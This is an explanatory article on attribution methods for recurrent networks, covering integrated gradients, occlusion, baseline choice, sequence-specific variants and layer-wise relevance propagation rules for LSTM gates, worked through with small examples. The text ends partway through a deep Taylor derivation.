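# Saliency methods for recurrent networks: finding which inputs drive a prediction, and using the scores as rewards

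## What does it mean to ask which inputs drove a recurrent network's prediction?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time, such as a sentence word by word or a weather record day by day. After each element, it updates its state, a list of numbers that serves as its memory, and computes its output from that state. The state stays the same size however long the sequence is, so it can't simply store a copy of everything that came before. Someone who sees only the final output, such as a flood forecast, can't directly tell whether last week's rain or snow from three months ago produced it.

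Saliency methods try to fill that gap by giving every input an attribution score, a number for its share in one particular output. People mostly view these scores as heatmaps, with each word or day coloured by its score. Some researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, have put the scores to a more demanding use, as the rewards themselves.

Recurrent networks are still used in 2026, although transformers have replaced them in much of language processing. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) presents a global river-flow model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The model's core is a single layer of long short-term memory (LSTM), the best-known recurrent design. It processes 180 days of weather at a time and was trained on records from 18,588 river basins. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) describes released language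 models, such as Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, that combine newer kinds of recurrent layers with a few attention layers.

### Unrolling the loop

In its simplest form a recurrent network applies one formula over and over:

$$h_t = \phi(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector of input features at step $t$, $h_t$ is the state after that step, and $\phi$ is a squashing function such as tanh. Training sets the weights $W$ and $U$ and the bias $b$, and the network uses the same values at every step.

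The formula describes a loop, which makes it awkward to trace credit from the output back to an input. The usual remedy is to unroll the loop by drawing a separate copy of the network for each step and connecting the state of each copy to the next. A sequence of 100 steps becomes a feed-forward network 100 copies deep, with shared weights and a new input at every copy. The computation is unchanged, but each input now has its own place in the graph, and a definite set of paths leads from $x_3$, say, to the output. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) rely on unrolling when they adapt layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output value backwards through a network. Its principle works on any graph without cycles, including an unrolled recurrent network.

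The paths differ a lot in length, from one copy of the network for the last input to all of the copies for the first. In simple recurrent networks, the training signal tends to shrink or grow too large over such distances, and the network then learns mostly from the most recent inputs. The LSTM was designed to address this problem.

### Inside an LSTM

An LSTM keeps its memory in cells and controls them with gates. A gate is a value between 0 and 1 that multiplies a signal. In the common version that Arras and colleagues use, each step consists of six equations:

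$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= g(W_z x_t + U_z y_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{cell input}\\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i y_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f y_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o y_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
y_t &= o_t \odot h(c_t) && \text{cell output}
\end{aligned}
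$$

The functions $g$ and $h$ are usually tanh, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. (This $h$ is a function, not the state $h_t$ of the simpler network.)

The cell input $z_t$ is the new content available at step $t$. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell, and the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old content stays. The cell state $c_t$ is the sum of what enters and what stays. The output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state reaches the rest of the network as the output $y_t$. For example, suppose a cell holds 4, and at the next step $z_t = 1$ and $i_t = 0.5$. The cell then holds 4.5 if $f_t = 1$, but only 0.5 if $f_t = 0$, because none of the old 4 stays.

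An LSTM can connect an output to an input from long ago because a forget gate near 1 keeps old content almost unchanged. But the gates also make an input's contribution harder to trace, since it depends on later inputs. As Arras and colleagues point out, a later input can erase an earlier one through the forget gate, or the output gate can hide stored content until a later input opens it.

A second complication is that the current input $x_t$ appears in the equations for the cell input and all three gates. An input can therefore affect the prediction as content, by being stored, or as control, by changing what happens to other content, and the two effects multiply.

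### One score per step

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard definition of an attribution. For a network with input features $x_1, \dots, x_N$, an attribution is a list of $N$ numbers, one for each feature's contribution to a chosen output. The number is positive if the feature pushed the output up and negative if it pushed the output down.

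In a sequence each step usually has several features. Arras and colleagues analysed a network for film reviews in which every word enters as 60 numbers, and nobody wants 60 scores for a word. They add them up, so that the score of step $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_d R_{t,d}$$

where $d$ runs over the features of that step. This is convenient but it loses something: a step whose features score +3 and −3 ends up with the same zero as a step that did nothing. The scores also belong to one output only. The review network has five outputs, from very negative to very positive, so one sentence has five different sets of scores.

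### Sensitivity and contribution

How much an input mattered can mean either the output's sensitivity to it or its contribution to the output. Sensitivity is how the output would change if the input changed a little. The plain gradient, the derivative of the output with respect to the input, measures this. Contribution is how much of the output came from the input.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with two investments. In their example, the capital after ten years is $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$, with 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second. An extra dollar adds 10 dollars to the final capital if it goes into the second investment, but only 1.05 if it goes into the first. Yet the first investment contributes 105,000 of the final 115,000 dollars. Both rankings are correct, and which one to use depends on whether the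 goal is to decide where to put new money (sensitivity) or to explain the final balance (contribution).

Sensitivity and contribution also have different units, so checking a score's units can show which of the two a method computes. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of such methods in geoscience, notes that sensitivity has units of output per unit of input, while contribution has units of output. It illustrates the difference with the function $\sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$. When both inputs are 0, the output is 1. A small change in $X_1$ changes the output by about the same amount, and a small change in $X_2$ barely changes it, yet the whole output comes from the cosine term, which depends on $X_2$.

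A feature's contribution can only be measured against a point of comparison. If that point is an input of zero, neither feature contributed anything here, because both are already zero. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) attribute this need for comparison to how people generally assign blame: to call something a cause, people compare what happened with what would have happened without it. In a network, a baseline input represents that absence. The baseline is typically a black image for pictures and a row of zeros for many other inputs. Changing it may change the contributions.

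Contribution is the natural choice when the scores are used as rewards. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) developed *RUDDER* for tasks in which the reward arrives long after the actions that earned it. They reject sensitivity mainly because it measures the effect of slightly perturbing an action, which leaves out what the action contributed. Many actions, such as picking up a coin, also can't be changed slightly.

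### Completeness and faithfulness

If contributions are shares, they ought to add up to the thing shared. This property is completeness. With $F$ for the network's output, $x$ for the input and $x'$ for the baseline,

$$\sum_t R_t = F(x) - F(x')$$

Researchers who work on relevance propagation usually call this property conservation and require the scores to sum to $F(x)$ itself. This is equivalent to completeness when the baseline output is zero. Sundararajan and colleagues consider completeness clearly desirable when a model's numeric output matters and not just its top label, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. The numeric value also matters for rewards.

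Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores, though, so the individual scores can still be absurd. Scores of 1,000 and −998 satisfy completeness if the total should be 2. A method could also assign the entire output to the first step of every sequence and meet the requirement every time.

Faithfulness is the degree to which the scores reflect what the network computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They worry about cases like a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. Giving the judge that explanation may be worse than giving none.

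Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary heatmap system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting the model's mistakes, even though every heatmap would be false. So users' approval and improved performance are not evidence of faithfulness. Because an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, Jacovi and Goldberg ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, rather than requiring it to be perfectly faithful.

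Faithfulness therefore has no formula like the one for completeness. Samek, Arras and colleagues acknowledge in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that the field has no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation. A very small example shows why.

### A moneybag and two coins

Arras and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict the return, or total reward, of a game from the record of an episode. In the game, an agent moves left or right along a line, where it can find a moneybag and some coins. A coin counts only if the agent collects it after the moneybag, and the agent receives the whole reward at the end.

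Cut the game down to three steps. At step 1 the agent may pick up the bag ($m = 1$, otherwise 0), and at steps 2 and 3 it may pick up a coin ($c_1$ and $c_2$, likewise 1 or 0). The return is

$$F = m(c_1 + c_2)$$

and an agent that takes everything earns $F = 2$. Assume the network predicts this perfectly, so that no oddity in the scores can come from a mistake in the prediction. Take as the baseline an episode in which the agent picks up nothing, which earns 0. A complete attribution must then divide 2 among three inputs. But how?

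| Reasoning | Bag $m$ | Coin $c_1$ | Coin $c_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the bag there is no return, so the bag earned it | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The return counts coins, and the bag is only a permit | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Each counted coin takes a coin and the bag, so they split it | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| The full return takes all three pickups, so they share equally | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ |

Every row adds up to 2 and has a decent argument behind it. The argument for the top row isn't decisive, because there is also no return without any coins, so the same reasoning would assign the full 2 to the coins.

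Multiplied out, the function is $F = mc_1 + mc_2$, so each term depends on two inputs. Neither the bag alone nor the coins alone are worth anything. The full value of 2 comes from pairs of inputs, but an attribution gives scores only to individual inputs. Ancona and colleagues prove more generally that, for a group of common methods, the scores can match the effect of removing every possible set of inputs only if the model behaves linearly. One number per input is too few to describe how inputs interact.

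Even with more careful principles, we still have to choose between attribution rules. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$ and a baseline of zero for both. Their method, integrated gradients, attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, the input that sets the minimum. Another rule, from the economics of cost sharing, attributes ½ to each input. Both rules are based on respectable axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between them "somewhat subjective".

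Although more than one answer can be right, some are wrong. Suppose the game also has a coin that the agent picks up before it has the bag. That coin never affects the return, so a method that gives it a share is wrong.

Looking inside the network doesn't settle the question either, because different LSTMs can compute the same $F$. One could store the bag in a memory cell and use it to open the input gate of a second cell, which counts coins as they arrive. The network that Arras and colleagues trained on the full game learned something close to this. Another could count both coins regardless of the bag and let the bag open the output gate at the end. In the three-step game, both networks give the same output in all eight possible episodes. Sundararajan and colleagues hold that the inputs must therefore receive identical scores in both, because credit for an output does not depend on how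 the network computes it. Anyone who takes faithfulness to mean accuracy about the network's internal process has some reason to disagree. In both networks the bag acts only through a gate and the coins supply the signal it controls, so a method that works backwards through the network needs a rule for how much credit a gate should get.

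## How do integrated gradients and other gradient methods score the inputs?

Gradient methods need no special rule for gates because they treat the whole network as a function from inputs to output and use only its derivatives. A forward pass runs the network on a sequence. A single backward pass through the unrolled network then computes the derivative of the output with respect to every input.

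### Three simple scores

The plain gradient uses the derivative itself as the score of feature $d$ at step $t$:

$$R_{t,d} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

The gradient measures sensitivity, but summing it over the features of a step can cancel it out. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of an LSTM by hand so that it checks whether a string has more a's than b's. The letter a enters as (1, 0) and b as (0, 1). Raising the first number increases the count exactly as much as raising the second decreases it, so the two derivatives sum to zero. Every letter of every string therefore scores zero.

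Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's value:

$$R_{t,d} = x_{t,d}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}}$$

In Hao's network, multiplying the gradient by the input removes the derivative for the absent letter, so each *a* gets a positive score and each *b* a negative one. In a linear model such as the two investments, the product is exactly the input's contribution. In other models it is an extrapolation that assumes the slope at the actual input holds all the way down to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this fails with the function $1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and stays flat after $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the input scores zero, although it produced the whole output. Gates and tanh units flatten out in much the same way.

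Occlusion uses no gradient. It sets an input to zero and records how far the output falls:

$$R_{t,d} = F(x) - F(x \text{ with } x_{t,d} = 0)$$

This takes one extra forward pass for every input.

In the three-step game, the return is $F = m(c_1 + c_2)$. If the agent picks up the bag and both coins, all three inputs equal 1. The derivative is $c_1 + c_2 = 2$ for the bag and $m = 1$ for each coin, so gradient times input gives scores of 2, 1 and 1. Occlusion gives the same scores because removing the bag lowers the return from 2 to 0, and removing one coin lowers it from 2 to 1.

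These scores add up to 4, twice the return, because both methods give the full value of each term, $mc_1$ and $mc_2$, once to the bag and again to the coin. A product of five inputs would be counted five times. Long products are normal in an LSTM, where content passes through one gate after another. The excess may not matter much for a heatmap, but an agent rewarded with these scores would receive 4 for an episode whose return is 2.

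### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients (IG), the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope on the way from a baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d} = (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The network receives the baseline when $\alpha$ is 0, the real sequence when $\alpha$ is 1, and a blend of the two for values in between.

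Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the output along the path, so that $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_{t,d} (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d})\, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives

$$F(x) - F(x') = \int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\, d\alpha = \sum_{t,d} \mathrm{IG}_{t,d}$$

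At each point of the path, every input gets the part of the change that its own movement causes, and nothing counts twice.

In the coin game with a baseline of zero, all three inputs equal $\alpha$ along the path. The derivative for the bag is therefore $2\alpha$, and for each coin it is $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_m = \int_0^1 2\alpha\, d\alpha = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_{c_1} = \mathrm{IG}_{c_2} = \int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

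The sum is 2, as it should be.

For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so a program averages the gradient at $n$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d} \approx (x_{t,d} - x'_{t,d})\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}}\Big(x' + \tfrac{k}{n}(x - x')\Big)$$

With 20 points, the scores in the coin game are 1.05, 0.525 and 0.525, and their sum is 5% too high. With 100 points, it is 1% too high. Sundararajan and colleagues find that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, and they advise checking the sum and adding points if the error is too large. For an LSTM translation system, they used 100 to 1,000 points because the network is so nonlinear.

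Integrated gradients (IG) needs one forward and one backward pass for each point on its path, however many inputs there are. *NeuralHydrology* (2019) applied IG with 1,000 points to an LSTM whose input is 365 days of five weather measurements. Occlusion would need 1,825 extra forward passes for the same sequence, and twice as many for two years of weather.

Using more points may improve the sum of the scores more than their ranking. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, raised the number of points from 50 to 250 for BERT, a transformer language model. The error in the sum fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but the effect of masking the top-scoring words, a common test of a ranking, only rose from 0.345 to 0.352. So 50 points may be enough for a heatmap but too few when the values of the scores matter.

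### The axioms behind the method

Sundararajan and colleagues argue for IG mainly from axioms. They had found that experiments couldn't separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from unnatural test inputs. Two of their requirements have already come up, completeness and identical scores for networks that compute the same function (implementation invariance). The others are:

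- **Sensitivity:** if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score. The plain gradient breaks this rule wherever the function is flat.
- **No credit for irrelevant features:** a feature that the function doesn't depend on scores zero. A coin picked up before the bag is an example.
- **Linearity:** if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
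- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the function, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

With the zero baseline, these rules determine the scores in the coin game. By linearity, we can score $mc_1$ and $mc_2$ separately and add the results. In $mc_1$, the second coin is irrelevant and the bag and the first coin are interchangeable, so the bag and the first coin each get ½. Likewise, the bag and the second coin each get ½ from $mc_2$, so the bag's total is 1.

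Without the symmetry requirement, many more methods are possible. Sundararajan and colleagues use a theorem from the economics of cost sharing to show that only path methods always satisfy the other requirements. A path method integrates gradients along a route from baseline to input, whether straight or not. All four divisions of the return in the earlier table come from such routes. If the coins fade in first and the bag second, the bag gets 2 and the coins get nothing. If the bag fades in first, each coin gets 1. If the coins lag behind, with a value of $\alpha^2$ when the bag is at $\alpha$, the bag and each coin get ⅔. The straight line is the only route that respects symmetry for every function.

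Averaging over several routes can also preserve symmetry. One such method introduces the inputs one at a time and averages over every possible order. It also gives 1, ½ and ½ here, but the number of orders grows factorially with the length of the sequence.

Implementation invariance is also limited, since it covers only networks whose outputs are equal for every input. Hao built LSTMs that detect certain ordered pairs of letters and varied one scaling factor. Three of these networks, with factors less than 0.001 apart, had identical classifications for every string but visibly different IG heatmaps.

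### What fading does to a sequence

IG scales the inputs at every time step together. Halfway along a path from an all-zero input, each word vector in a sentence is halved and usually matches no real word, and each day in a weather record has half its rain and half its temperature. The network never trained on inputs like these. The problem compounds in a recurrent network because the scaled inputs also affect the gates, which act at every step.

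A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a cell must keep a stored value of 1 for 100 steps, and the forget gate at each step is $\sigma(10x - 5)$, with $x = 1$ throughout. On the real sequence the gate is 0.993, and 51% of the content survives. With the inputs at half strength the gate is 0.5 and practically nothing survives, and even at 80% strength less than 1% does. The output therefore stays close to zero for most of the path and rises sharply near the end, when all the gates open together. IG gives the stored content about 0.04 of the final 0.51, or 8%, and divides the rest among the 100 inputs that kept the gates open. If only the content had faded, while the other steps kept their real values, IG would have given it the entire 0.51.

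In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) criticize ordinary IG on time series for running the model on unfamiliar inputs and for never testing what happens when a temporal pattern breaks. IG scales the whole series together, which preserves the proportions between past and present values. For example, a dip in blood pressure followed by a recovery is still a dip and a recovery when scaled to 30%.

Integrated gradients can also give too much weight to the faded part of the path. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports that in large language models, the gradients are large near the zero end, where the inputs are least realistic, and that this part of the path dominates the integral. The distortion therefore has no consistent direction to correct for.

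### Choosing a baseline

A different baseline changes both the route and the difference to be explained. In the coin game, IG gives these scores to the same episode:

| Baseline episode | Its return | Bag | Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing picked up | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 2 |
| Bag but no coins | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Both coins but no bag | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Half of everything (an average) | ½ | ¾ | ⅜ | ⅜ | 1½ |

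An input that has the same value in both episodes scores zero, however important it is. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, and the top three rows all meet that condition. They also want the baseline to contain no signal, and only the first of those rows meets both conditions. With real data, it is harder to tell which baseline contains no signal.

The usual baseline, the zero vector, doesn't correspond to any word in a text, but Sundararajan and colleagues found that it works well, and they explain this by saying that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. Its weakness is that scores are multiplied by $x - x'$. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that features at or near zero can therefore hardly get a score, so dark objects drop out of image heatmaps. Similarly,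 a dry day in a weather record gets no score for rainfall, even if the lack of rain is the whole reason for a drought forecast. If the data are rescaled to have a mean of zero, days with average rainfall get no score instead.

Padding, the filler that brings texts to equal length, may not be neutral. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports that a language model gave an output of 1.12 when its input was only 100 padding tokens. The output was 0.07 for 100 copies of the mask token, which stands for a hidden word during training. Enguehard also prefers the mask token, because an untrained padding vector could lie close to a meaningful word by chance. But a recurrent network that never trained on masked words has no such token to use.

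With an average input as the baseline, the score measures how unusual each value is. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) replaces each measurement with the median for that variable but keeps its time and type. This gave more faithful scores than the alternative baseline for every method tested. However, an average of many variables may describe a state that never occurs, like the half-bag in the table. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) raises this problem for climate and weather models and adds that even a path between two real states can cross physically meaningless ones.

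Expected gradients, which *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) describes as a generalisation of IG, uses several real sequences as baselines instead of an impossible average sequence. It averages the scores over baselines drawn from the training data, so the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output over the baselines. The blends between each baseline and the input may still be unrealistic.

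### Versions made for sequences

Enguehard's sequential IG fades one word at a time and keeps the rest of the sentence intact. The baseline for word $t$ is the original sentence $x$ with only that word masked, written $\bar{x}^{(t)}$, so completeness now holds separately for each word:

$$\sum_d R_{t,d} = F(x) - F(\bar{x}^{(t)})$$

The right-hand side is the word's occlusion score, computed with a mask instead of zero. Sequential IG therefore gives each word its occlusion score, apart from a final rescaling, and the integral only divides that score among the word's features. One forward pass per word would be enough for the heatmap. In the coin game, with zero instead of the mask, the scores before rescaling are again 2, 1 and 1.

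On short film-review sentences, masking the top 20% of words changed BERT's prediction by 0.392 when sequential IG chose the words and by 0.345 when ordinary IG did. Sequential IG also scores words by masking them, so this test somewhat favors it. On longer reviews with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, ordinary IG did better, with a change of 0.441 compared with 0.404 for sequential IG. Scoring 2,000 of the longer reviews took around five days each for BERT and RoBERTa. All the models were transformers.

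Jang and colleagues look for a middle way with TIMING. It picks random stretches of the sequence, fades only those and leaves the rest at full strength. With a mask $M$ that is 1 for faded values and 0 for the others, the score is

$$R_{t,d} = \mathbb{E}_M\!\left[x_{t,d} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,d}}\big(\alpha M \odot x + (1 - M) \odot x\big)\, d\alpha \;\middle|\; M_{t,d} = 1\right]$$

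where $\mathbb{E}_M$ is an average over random masks that include the value in question. To save time, the program draws one new mask for each point of the path instead of computing a full integral for every mask. The network now meets broken temporal patterns, and its inputs stay closer to real ones.

The scores no longer satisfy completeness. Suppose that when we score one input in the coin game, each of the others fades with probability ½. A coin then scores ½ if the bag fades with it and 1 if the bag stays, for an average of ¾, and the bag averages 1½. The scores total 3, halfway between IG's 2 and occlusion's 4.

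The main test used a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, trained to predict deaths from intensive-care records. Jang and colleagues deleted the 50 highest-scoring values one by one and added up the changes in the prediction, a measure they call cumulative prediction difference. TIMING scored 0.366 and ordinary IG scored 0.342, each with a standard error of 0.021. A version that faded single values at random, rather than in stretches, scored about 0.35. A second test covered six datasets, and the gain over the best competing method varied among them from 1% to 110%.

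An outside comparison was less favourable to TIMING. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, ran TIMING and IG on a forecaster that isn't recurrent and combined two deletion tests into one score. TIMING led IG by 0.660 to 0.567 on one dataset, but its lead was much smaller on the other two (0.555 to 0.547 and 0.771 to 0.768). Occluding short stretches of the input beat both methods on two of the three datasets.

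Other variants change what is faded or in what order. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) applies IG to transformed data, so it can score frequencies instead of single moments. This helps when no one moment carries much information. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) changes the path to follow a causal graph of the inputs. It keeps completeness, but the user has to supply the graph.

The method with the largest gain on an LSTM uses the sequence's own past as the baseline. *Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) studies why predictions change in monitoring systems that make a new prediction at every step from a sliding window of recent data. Its method, SWING, follows a path from the preceding window to the current one through the real windows in between, so only the short stretches between neighbouring windows are blends. SWING averages over several such paths, which makes the scores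 sum exactly to the change in the prediction.

On an LSTM that predicts deterioration in intensive care, the cumulative prediction difference (multiplied by 1,000) was 13.42 for IG, 14.99 for TIMING and 23.87 for SWING. Kim and colleagues replaced each deleted value with the last one before it. Setting values to zero instead made the inputs far less realistic and, in a separate check, raised SWING's result from 12.98 to 28.12. The earlier TIMING figures came from setting values to zero, which is a reason to be careful with them. But filling in the previous value also suits SWING, because its baseline is the previous window.

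The advantage is also less clear over longer gaps. For changes across 24 steps, a version without the past-window baseline or the path through past windows scored 45.82, ahead of the full method's 41.07. But the full method was much better at identifying unimportant values. Deleting the 50 values it scored lowest moved the prediction by 60, compared with 104 for the simpler version.

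## How does layer-wise relevance propagation pass credit back through an LSTM?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the value of one output and passes it backwards from unit to unit until it reaches the inputs. The amount assigned to each unit is its relevance, and an input's relevance is its score.

At every step back through the network, LRP needs a rule for dividing a unit's relevance among the units that fed it. Once the rules are chosen, LRP takes only one forward pass and one backward pass, while integrated gradients (IG) takes a pair of passes for every point on its path.

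Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended LRP to LSTMs. They point out that every connection in an LSTM is either a weighted sum or the product of a gate and a signal. A squashing function such as tanh needs no separate rule because its single input receives all the relevance of its output.

### Dividing a weighted sum

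Suppose unit $k$ computes the sum $s_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k$ from the values $a_j$ of the units below it. Write $R_{j \leftarrow k}$ for the relevance that unit $k$ passes down to unit $j$. LRP requires that

$$\sum_j R_{j \leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j \leftarrow k}$$

Unit $k$ passes all of its relevance back to the units that feed it, and unit $j$ adds up the relevance it receives from all the units it feeds. This is called local conservation, and electric current follows the same law where wires meet. If it holds at every unit, the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, and the inputs' scores sum to the output $F(x)$.

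Local conservation fixes the total but not the shares. The usual choice for a weighted sum is the epsilon rule, which divides the relevance in proportion to what each input added:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{s_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(s_k)}\, R_k$$

The small positive number $\epsilon$ is a stabiliser that keeps the denominator away from zero. A typical value is 0.001.

The bias and the stabiliser can each absorb some relevance. Suppose a unit's sum is 2, made up of 3 from one input, −1.5 from another and 0.5 from the bias. If its relevance is also 2, the inputs get 3 and −1.5 and the bias gets 0.5 (ignoring the tiny $\epsilon$). The bias has no inputs to pass its 0.5 back to, so the inputs' scores sum to 1.5 instead of 2. An LSTM adds its biases at every step, so this loss can recur throughout the sequence.

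The stabiliser matters when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2.99 to a unit with no bias and a relevance of 1. Without a stabiliser, the inputs would get relevances of 300 and −299. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, they get about 273 and −272, and 9% of the unit's relevance is lost. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, they get only about 27 and −27, but 91% is lost.

In 2017, Arras and colleagues also tried a version that conserves all the relevance by spreading the bias's share evenly over the inputs. In the example with a bias, the inputs would get 3.25 and −1.25. But an input of zero would also get a share, even though it added nothing to the sum. By default, they let each bias absorb its own share.

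Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) prove in *Not Just a Black Box* that LRP and gradient times input give identical scores in networks built from piecewise-linear units, provided that the biases count in the denominator and $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero. An LSTM's squashing functions break this equality. On the way back through a tanh unit with sum $s$, gradient times input multiplies by the slope of tanh at $s$, while LRP in effect multiplies by $\tanh(s)/s$, the average slope between 0 and $s$. At $s = 3$ the slope is 0.01 but the average slope is 0.33, so LRP still passes credit through a unit that has flattened out.

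### Four rules for a gated product

The epsilon rule needs parts that add up, and a product has none. Let the product be

$$p = \sigma(v)\,\tanh(u)$$

where $v$ is the sum that enters the gate and $u$ is the sum that enters the signal. Gradient times input in effect gives the full relevance of $p$ to both factors, which is why its scores in the coin game added up to 4 instead of 2. A rule that conserves relevance has to split it. In their 2019 work, Arras and colleagues compare four ways to do so. The last column shows the shares of gate and signal when $v = 2$, $u = -1$ and the product has a relevance of 1.

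| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal (LRP-all) | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 and 1 |
| Proportional (LRP-prop) | $\frac{v}{v+u} R_p$ | $\frac{u}{v+u} R_p$ | 2 and −1 |
| Proportional by absolute value (LRP-abs) | $\frac{\lvert v\rvert}{\lvert v\rvert+\lvert u\rvert} R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert u\rvert}{\lvert v\rvert+\lvert u\rvert} R_p$ | ⅔ and ⅓ |
| Half each (LRP-half) | $\frac12 R_p$ | $\frac12 R_p$ | ½ and ½ |

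The proportional rule has the same form as the epsilon rule, although the network never adds $v$ and $u$ together. It becomes unstable when $v$ and $u$ have opposite signs. With $v = 2$ and $u = -1.9$, the gate gets 20 times the relevance being shared and the signal gets −19 times. Arras and colleagues had to raise the stabiliser from 0.001 to 0.2 for this rule in one of their experiments.

Absolute values remove the instability, but they give the same share to a gate with a sum of −5, which is almost shut (0.007), and a gate with a sum of 5, which is almost fully open (0.993). The half rule does not use the values.

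The gate affects relevance under LRP-all because it has already scaled the signal in the forward pass. Say two signals are both 1, their gates are 0.9 and 0.1, and a cell adds the two products. The products then receive 90% and 10% of the cell's relevance before LRP-all applies. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) expresses the same idea by treating a gate as a weight that changes from step to step, so the epsilon rule covers the product without a separate rule.

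Arras and colleagues also argue from the purpose of gates, which is to control the flow of information, not to represent it. But a trained LSTM may not use its gates that way. The researchers suspect that LSTMs with several memory cells sometimes store numbers in gates, because LRP-all became less accurate on simple arithmetic when they added cells. Even so, LRP-all did far better than the other three rules in their tests on ordinary LSTMs.

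The same disagreement arises wherever a network multiplies two signals. *GAMER-MRIL identifies Disability-Related Brain Changes in Multiple Sclerosis* (2023) rejects LRP-all for a network that takes brain scans as input, because both of the factors the network multiplies contribute information. It splits the relevance between the factors according to their absolute values after squashing, since the sums before squashing have no fixed scale.

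Transformers multiply values by attention weights. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) compares a version of LRP that gives the attention weights no relevance with AttnLRP, which gives relevance to both the weights and the values. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between them, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). LRP-all is still used for LSTMs. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues set the gates' share to zero in the LSTM example in *Explaining Temporal Graph Neural Networks via Feature-induced Information Flow* (2026).

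### The Taylor argument for LRP-all

Arras and colleagues support LRP-all with deep Taylor decomposition, a framework for deriving LRP rules. It treats a unit's relevance as a function of the unit's inputs and expands that function around a nearby root, a point where the function is zero. Each first-order term of the expansion gives one input's share of the relevance.

For the gated product, the function is

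$$R(v, u) = \sigma(v)\,\tanh(u)\,c$$

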